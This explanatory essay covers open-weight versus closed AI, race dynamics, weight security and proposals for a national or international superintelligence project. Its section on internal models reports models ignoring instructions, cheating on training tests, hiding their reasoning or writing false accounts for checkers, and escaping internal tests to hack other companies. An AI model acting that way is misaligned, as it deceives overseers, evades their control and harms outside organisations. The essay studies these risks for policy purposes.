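By 2026 the positions had partly reversed. Meta, whose Llama models had made it the best-known American supporter of open weights, launched Muse Spark in April for use only through its own servers, according to Epoch AI's data. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 152 scored by Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model that spring. Meta could therefore withdraw most of the wide access that Zuckerberg promised in August.

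American companies have adopted Chinese models. The House committees published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation that drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the companies were using the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees found that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no open American model offered similar quality at a similar price.

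The chairmen compare the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2012 a House committee warned that Huawei's equipment threatened American networks, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

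They also worry that Chinese companies will stop being generous once customers depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Customers could keep the models they had already downloaded, which is an advantage over a subscription, but those models would soon fall behind without updates. To avoid depending on a few companies, customers therefore need somebody to keep releasing good open models, and at the moment that depends heavily on a few Chinese firms.

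The committees want America to build its own open models, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index. The Chinese company Alibaba had released an open-weight model less than two weeks earlier that scored 146. American open models would reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden Chinese influence, but they wouldn't prevent misuse, because a criminal can retrain an American model just as easily.

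### Why a few months matter to every other option

If open models follow closed ones by about six months, a closed developer's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability from the public for about that long. AISI treats this as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Defenders had Mythos Preview for less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says it then released them under a permissive licence.

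The lag also limits how long the leading companies can usefully slow down by themselves. Suppose they are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of their normal speed, while the developers behind them continue at full speed. Those developers catch up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. A six-month lead therefore lasts a year if the leaders go at half speed, and six months if they stop. After that, their slowdown no longer limits how advanced the most capable AI is.

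This calculation may be too pessimistic, because some followers learn from the leaders. The House committees say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and trained their own systems to imitate them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high. Better methods could explain this as well as copying could. If copying matters a lot, the followers will slow down when they have nothing new to copy. If the leaders went at half speed and the followers at three-quarters speed, the followers would take two years to close a six-month gap. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and planning a long slowdown around the more hopeful one would be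 risky.

Rules that apply only to closed models have the same weakness. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk have so far covered certain closed frontier models and apparently no open ones. A single national project would share this weakness, unless it was so far ahead that six months no longer mattered.

### Would the same arguments hold for superintelligence?

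CSET observed that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening more capable ones later. This position is consistent because several reasons for releasing current models depend on those models' limited capabilities.

Having many defenders works fairly well against today's cyberattacks because people can usually fix a software flaw once they know about it. A superintelligence might help someone find an attack that nobody can stop in time, such as the germ in Bostrom's example. Any one of the people who had downloaded it could then cause a disaster.

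Misalignment would also matter much more in a superintelligence. In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This is mostly a nuisance in a current model, which the user can shut down. If a superintelligence was pursuing goals that nobody intended, shutting down one copy wouldn't help much while thousands of others were running on private machines, and its developer couldn't fix them all. Public study of the weights might reveal the problem, but researchers would get them at the same time as everyone else.

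The argument about power is harder to dismiss, since a monopoly on superintelligence would be far worse than one on chatbots. But open release would also be less able to prevent it. In Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison, a four-month lag amounted to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI began to improve itself and progress became four times as fast, the same lag would amount to 32 points, about the difference between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. Everyone else would have a model, but it might be of little use against the leading company's internal model.

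To avoid this, the leader would have to release its newest model immediately, leaving no time to prepare defenses or find out whether the model was safe. So the form of openness that would do most to prevent a monopoly is also the most dangerous if the model is misaligned. Someone who thinks misalignment is very unlikely might reasonably prefer that risk to permanent rule by one company. But nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence would be safe to release, and a mistake would be permanent.

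The marginal-risk test also needs some adjustment here. If each developer compares its new model only with the last one somebody else released, every step can look small while the total danger becomes very large. Z.ai could say that GLM-5.3 was only somewhat better than Kimi K3, and the next company could say the same about GLM-5.3. It would be safer to ask whether defenders can already cope with what the new model can do, and to keep the weights closed until they can. Defenders will often be able to cope already with the models that most companies use to answer customers or write code.

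## Should one closed project build superintelligence?

If superintelligence would be too dangerous to release, whoever builds it has to do so in private and keep it from being stolen. Several companies are trying to do this, each handling its own security while competing with rivals. Some people propose replacing them with a single project, owned or supervised by one government or several.

### One American project

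Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be in charge of developing superintelligence. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers could remain employees of their companies, which could contract with the government as Boeing does and sell civilian products once the most dangerous period was over.

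Aschenbrenner is mainly forecasting a government project, because he doesn't believe any government would leave such a decisive weapon to a start-up. But he also thinks it is the best of several bad options. He argues that a private company can't keep out Chinese spies, and that a chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on courts, Congress and a military chain of command, which have survived for centuries, than on a company's board. He isn't confident the project would be competent. He suggests the Senate should confirm its key officials, since Congress as a whole knew nothing about the Manhattan Project.

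In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted to race to AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to win partly so that the project could slow down. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners the following February and found a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI.

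The government might not have to nationalise any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the president could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control who gets essential supplies. If the project took all the chips needed to train frontier models, nobody else could train one. It is disputed whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. The United States has announced no such project so far.

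### Projects shared between countries

People often call the multinational version a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The name is a little misleading, because CERN publishes its results and most of these projects would keep theirs secret.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single secure facility for the whole world. It would be illegal for anyone but the consortium to train models above a certain amount of compute. *Taking control* (2023) adds security clearances, an isolated network and democratic oversight. The plan depends on the ban, which would let the consortium take as long as it liked to learn how to control its models. Otherwise it would have to compete with other developers, and would probably be slower than them.

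Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is named after an organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment, which at first gave the United States by far the most influence, whereas CERN's members have one vote each. The Intelsat model is therefore easier for a country that is already ahead to accept, though it reassures other countries less. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill tentatively concludes that an international project is feasible and desirable, but expects the details of his draft to be wrong.

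Aschenbrenner also wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies to help build the superintelligence, much as Britain and the United States secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including some non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build their own. China could presumably accept this offer, but it would have to concede the race.

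### What a merger is supposed to achieve

A merged project could put several companies' compute into one model. If three companies with equal compute merged, the new project would have three times as much as each had before. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, tripling the compute is worth about 13 months of better methods, which is a substantial gain, but one the project gets only once.

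The merger would also make it easier to pause. Suppose three American companies are two months apart and the best Chinese company is a year behind the leader. If the leader pauses for six months because a test has gone badly, both American rivals overtake it. A merged project could pause for six months and still be ahead of the Chinese company. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead, and points out that separate companies could do it only if they coordinated.

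This plan fails if somebody steals the weights. A thief who copied them on the first day of the pause would immediately catch up with the project and wouldn't have to pause. The plan therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can keep out a determined state. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, concludes that American labs shouldn't advance the frontier at all until they can do so.

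### Can anyone keep the weights from a determined state?

RAND (2024), a research organisation that often works on national security, interviewed experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
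| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Restricted ways of using the weights, a programme to detect insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
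| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND found 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. The methods include hacking, bribery, reading the faint signals that equipment gives off, and armed break-ins. A company with the world's best software security can still lose its weights if somebody blackmails one of its researchers.

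The size of the weights does help protect them from theft. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and a building can physically limit how much data leaves it. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in under half an hour over an ordinary data-centre connection of ten gigabits a second. Copying it over a connection limited to one megabit a second would take about six months, long enough that somebody would probably notice.

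In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore much less certain than the table suggests.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted a more detailed plan for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. Any large transfer between enclaves would have to be carried by hand on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this might make it impossible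 to train one model across several sites.

The drafters hope that companies will be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Some of the work can't be hurried, because secure buildings and chips with the right protections take years to build. The security features of current commercial chips generally aren't designed to withstand an attacker who can physically tamper with them. A government that took over the labs tomorrow would still have to work with the same buildings and chips.

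A government could also offer things like deeper background checks, intelligence about foreign spies and soldiers to guard the site. The drafters don't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough. But government control doesn't guarantee security either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

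OpenAI and Anthropic are well short of level 5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a Financial Times report of 4 December, based on two people familiar with the matter, that put both companies at or just below level 3. Harjas reports that in July the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. Outsiders can't check this claim, but level 3 security wouldn't prevent such penetration.

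### Secrets that leave without the weights

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how to make its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, studied the theft of "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. A good method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. It also exists in documents, chat messages, laptops and the heads of dozens of employees. Limiting the data that leaves the building can't stop someone who remembers the idea.

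They found 44 ways for insights to leak. The experts they consulted thought that leaks through people were highly feasible even for weak attackers. An employee might innocently say too much in a conference talk or to a friend at another company. Published results can also help rivals, as when other groups reproduced GPT-2 within months of OpenAI describing it.

The main defence is to divide up the knowledge. One team might know how the project chooses its data and another how it trains the model, with very few people knowing both. At the highest levels, the project might also have to restrict travel, remote work and ordinary conversation. This would slow research and make it harder for colleagues to notice each other's mistakes. It would also reduce the benefit of the merger, since the project gains little from bringing the best researchers together if they can't discuss their work with each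 other.

Rivals can also train their own systems on a model's answers, which is called distillation. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned about this (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). They said that six companies based in China had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

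A single project could stop most distillation by refusing to sell access to its best model. It would then lose the income, and nobody outside the project could use the model. Competing companies can't easily do this, because their customers would go elsewhere, but by late 2026 some people inside the companies were considering it.

### Models that companies already keep inside

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released. She had more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Others wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only products made using them.

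The public has seen some of what the models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. Every rival also learned from this that such a model was possible.

Mills's sources described two problems in controlling the models. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account for whoever was checking. The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies didn't contradict them much. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of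 a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The events of the summer support this. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how models from both companies got out of internal tests and hacked other companies. Hugging Face had to defend itself against a model that its maker hadn't released. Secrecy keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it doesn't stop the model itself from misbehaving. The company is also likely to use its most capable model for its most sensitive work.

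Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because it shuts out most of the outsiders who Bostrom hoped would notice them. Only the company's staff and the embedded evaluators it admits can examine a model it has not released. Mills's sources could at least talk to a reporter. In a classified project, they might have been prosecuted for doing so, and the public might have learned about the Hugging Face attack without finding out who was responsible.

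Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, suggests ways to replace some of this scrutiny. Staff who thought the project was unsafe could formally dissent through a representative, who would keep their names secret. The project would have to settle the disagreement, not just record it. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to refuse permission for a new training run. Separate groups of people would estimate the risk and manage it, and both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

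She also wants a way to get warnings to top officials quickly. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC for urgent intelligence, and within a year it had cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would help if a model did something alarming overnight, though much less if the president had already decided that the project must not slow down.

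### Would one project be safer than several?

Forethought's note on a single Western project considers racing, security and power, and ends up tentatively against centralising.

A single project would do less to reduce racing than it first appears, because a government could instead restrain several companies through regulation. Without competitors, the project would also lose one reason to publish its safety work or expose other people's mistakes. Merging the American labs could also make the race with China worse. The Chinese government might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the weights, blockading Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made, or even resorting to sabotage.

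Bureaucracy might also slow a government project. Forethought lists this among the things that could shrink the American lead. Someone who thinks all the companies are moving too fast might count the delay as an advantage, as long as China didn't speed up.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on securing them. It would also be a much more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought therefore expects centralising to do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which is very capable and has the most reason to try harder. This is a problem for a plan whose main purpose is to stay ahead of China. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without merging them.

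Forethought opposes a merger mainly because it would replace several companies, each an independent centre of power, with a single project closely tied to one president. The project's founders could promise to sell access cheaply and stay out of politics. But as a monopoly, it wouldn't have to keep its customers happy to survive, as competing companies do, so it would keep those promises only as long as somebody could force it to. Forethought hasn't seen a plan that would reliably stop the project from ignoring its constraints once it had become extremely powerful.

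Aschenbrenner would answer that the American military could already seize power, and that the country guards against this with laws, courts and generals who would refuse an illegal order, not by giving private companies nuclear weapons. This is a good argument about today's army, which needs many people to cooperate, but it is weaker for superintelligence. Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president could do without generals for the same reason.

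Forethought's verdict also depends on how likely misaligned AI is to take over. Forethought puts the chance below 10%, and accepts that a high enough risk could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. But even someone who thinks the risk is 50% shouldn't automatically support a national project, because the project might not lower the risk at all if it made China race harder.

An international project would reduce some of these dangers and increase others. If China were a member, it would have much less reason to be alarmed, and no single president would be in control. But every government would want its own people inside to check that the others weren't cheating, and each of those people could be a spy. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens. That limit would be hard to meet if a few dozen governments each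 wanted their own people inside.

MAGIC would also be more powerful than any national project. A single Western project would still compete with China, whereas MAGIC would have no competitors, and *Taking control* would make it responsible for preventing anyone else from developing advanced AI illegally. Its members might oversee it well, but if they didn't, no outsider would have a comparable model and be able to object.

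### Does somebody have to end up in charge anyway?

Some people, including Aschenbrenner, support a single project because they think one is coming regardless, and that it would be better planned carefully than improvised in an emergency. Aschenbrenner thinks the government will need a couple of years to improve security and teach officials about the technology, and that by the time of a crisis the secrets will already have leaked.

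Forethought agrees that an early start would be better if centralisation were inevitable, but doubts that it is. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of companies, though not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. The government can also work closely with several companies, as it does with weapons makers.

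Self-improving AI is a more serious reason to expect a single winner, because one company might pull so far ahead that it had no real rivals. Companies now keep some models for internal use, which makes this easier to imagine. To limit the lead, Forethought suggests laws requiring the leading company to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective compute of its best one (effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips). The company would also have to sell the public cheap access to models close to its best. These rules would keep several companies in the race but would also spread dangerous models to more places, each with its own security.

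Forethought describes a more limited single project, which would do only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests. Private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. Western projects would not race each other to train the largest model, and customers would still have a choice. But the project would still hold the weights of the most capable models, and somebody would have to make sure that it never used them for anything else.

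## Why might developers race even when all of them would prefer not to?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard if both men want it. Both may sincerely want a pause and still race, because a developer's best choice can depend on what it expects its rivals to do.

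### A two-player example

In this invented example, two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Each scores the outcome from 0, for a catastrophe, to 1, for winning safely. If both hold back, each gets 0.7. If only one races, it causes a catastrophe with probability p₁. Otherwise, it gets 1 and the developer that held back gets *b*. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is p₂. Otherwise, each is equally likely to win, so each has an expected score of (1 − p₂)(1 + *b*)/2. The table gives one developer's expected score for three sets of numbers.

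| Numbers | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.2, *b* = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.6, *b* = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.6, *b* = 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

With the numbers in the top row, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives 0.9 instead of 0.7, and if the rival races, it gives 0.56 instead of 0.36. So both race and get 0.56, although both would get 0.7 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but who would both do better if neither confessed. Promises don't help here, because a developer that completely trusted its rival to hold back would still gain 0.2 by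 racing.

In the middle row, a catastrophe is much more likely. A developer whose rival holds back now does better by holding back too (0.7 against 0.6), but if the rival races, it does slightly better by racing (0.28 against 0.24). This is a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and anyone who doubts the others goes after a hare instead. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so trust matters a lot. With these numbers, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 29% likely to do the same.

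In the bottom row, losing is less bad, perhaps because the winner has agreed to share the benefits. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does. This is true for any *b* above 0.5.

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma without checking that the payoffs fit. Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that it is one only if each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, and all would be better off if nobody raced. He notes that in 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races both as prisoner's dilemmas and as stag hunts.

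Players in a prisoner's dilemma may also cooperate out of self-interest if they meet repeatedly, care enough about the future, and can catch and punish cheating. This helps much less if a developer could win permanently by cheating once. Outsiders can also change the payoffs. In the top row, a penalty of more than 0.2 for racing alone would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. This would work only if somebody could detect the racing, which is why proposals for an agreement emphasize verification so heavily.

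### How much safety would a leader give up?

Developers can also cut corners on safety to varying degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

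A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and could expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

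*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*.

So whenever the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, the laggard cuts its own safety enough to overtake, and the leader has to cut safety too to get back in front. This stops once the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/*e*. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still keep its lead.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. The laggard never builds anything, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader reckless. If enmity fell to 0.5, a leader with the same lead would choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would be 40%.

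Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random, average over the resulting leads, and compare three states of knowledge. The table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 2, so one team's lead in capability can be up to twice the most a team could gain by cutting corners.

| Average risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
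| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk, and so does making skill matter more relative to corner-cutting. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

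Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in this model, the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. Two teams that learn they are nearly level cut their safety precautions drastically. A team that learns it is far ahead can take more care, but that doesn't make up for the danger of near-ties. Bostrom drew on this result when he warned that openness about capabilities could make a race riskier.

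They suggest encouraging teams to merge, which favours a single project. But merging would help less if it increased enmity towards those left out. Forethought fears this would happen with China if the American labs merged.

The model leaves out time. In it, a team can't wait a year and learn how to make the same system safer, so the only way to be safe is to accept a lower score.

### When the laggard still has a chance

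Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, added time and luck. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. At each step, a state can wait or try to use what it has. Using a more powerful version improves its odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that reaches the third level can use the technology without risk, so states have good reason to wait.

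A race can be more dangerous when one developer is somewhat behind than when the race is close. If enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard uses it at once, because it expects to lose otherwise. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it becomes more careful. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck may not want to risk being caught cheating, and those who are hopelessly behind give up, but one who is only somewhat behind may see a short cut as the only way to win.

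In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the more capable team always wins when capabilities are public, so the weaker team has nothing to gain by taking risks. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a developer several months behind could still win by skipping its tests. If it could, a bigger lead wouldn't necessarily make the leader safer.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, where enmity between the two states is fairly low, both use their most powerful version at every opportunity if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is a little higher, the laggard waits, and above about 20% the leader waits too. A safety advance that cut the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because the states would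 start taking a risk they had avoided. A large enough improvement would still reduce the total risk, as would any improvement if the states were already using the most dangerous version at every stage.

Less enmity never increased the risk in their model. When several outcomes were stable, they reported the least risky one, so their results describe what happens when rivals coordinate fairly well. The model also assumes that both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

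### Could it be in a state's own interest to stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rival states might each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In the model, each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning, which *Racing to the Precipice* didn't allow.

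Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where small differences in capability matter a good deal. Both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between about 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust". Above about 8.9 times, each state should pause even if its rival races.

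The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the outcome of the race is twice as uncertain, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

The result can be different when one state is ahead. If its lead is moderate and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to race. The leader's pause wouldn't persuade the laggard to follow, however much the two trusted each other.

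Extinction would presumably be far more than nine times as bad as a safe victory would be good. So if governments believed there was a 15% risk of losing control, and that losing control meant extinction, the model implies that they should stop even if their rivals didn't. No government has stopped, which suggests that they think the danger is much smaller or that they don't make decisions this way. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, statements by experts and the creation of government AI safety institutes as evidence that concern is growing. This makes a moratorium more plausible, but a president may not share the public's concern. Two of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

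Their equations also define a pause more favourably than the word suggests. In the model, a state that pauses becomes perfectly safe but can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually gets a safe superintelligence. A real moratorium might instead last for decades or end before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

### What if rivals can watch each other?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that push a technology forward until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm wants to keep up with the other, but past a certain point it would rather stop if the other did too.

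If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where a firm with no rival would want to stop. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and want to stop too. But if the rival takes too long to find out, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Racing forever can then be stable, and if the firms do race forever, disaster is certain eventually.

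Distrust can also cause a race. Suppose each firm suspects that the other will never stop, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, even two sensible firms will race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. In the moderate case, detecting somewhat faster whether the other firm has stopped can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection solves this problem.

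A firm that can only stop for good has a harder choice than one that can slow down and speed up again. In September, after Amodei's call for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh published a second model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), in which firms can change speed whenever they like. In this model, a safety threshold rises steadily as safety research advances, but more slowly than a firm can race. There is risk only when at least one firm is above the threshold. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

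If *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress increases its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress reduces them, there are three cases:

- If the rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. Racing makes both more money even after allowing for the risk.
- If the rate is between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable. The firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
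- If the rate is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't. A leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety research goes half as fast as a racing firm. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. If safety research goes 90% as fast, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A disaster rate of 0.3 would lead to racing when safety research is slower, but favour pacing when it is faster. Safety research therefore helps more here than in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, because firms have to give up much less profit to stay safe.

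This is encouraging for supporters of pacing, but it depends on where the firms start. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes too long, and the leader keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' profits, so a risk low enough for both firms to prefer racing may be much too high for everyone else.

They then suppose that each firm can hide a new model until it deploys it, as companies increasingly do. This lets a firm race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't easily erase. In the middle case, if the risk isn't too high, pacing survives only when the period of secrecy is short enough. Embedded evaluators could help by reporting what companies have built internally. It is good for rivals to know about each other's progress in this model, whereas it was harmful in *Racing to the Precipice*, because firms here can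 respond to what they learn by slowing down together or by threatening to race if a rival cheats. In the earlier model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't punish anyone.

### How much would a common rule help?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with coordination using illustrative numbers. Its model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule holds all three to the same research effort, set at the level that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

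Each lab races for two reasons besides wanting its profits sooner. It counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and getting ahead improves its chance of winning the market. These causes reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them, and the result depends on which is removed first. If being early didn't help a lab win, the risk would be 12%, even though labs would still ignore most of the danger to the others. By this measure, competition for the market seems to explain nearly all of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and competition explains only about 39% of the gap.

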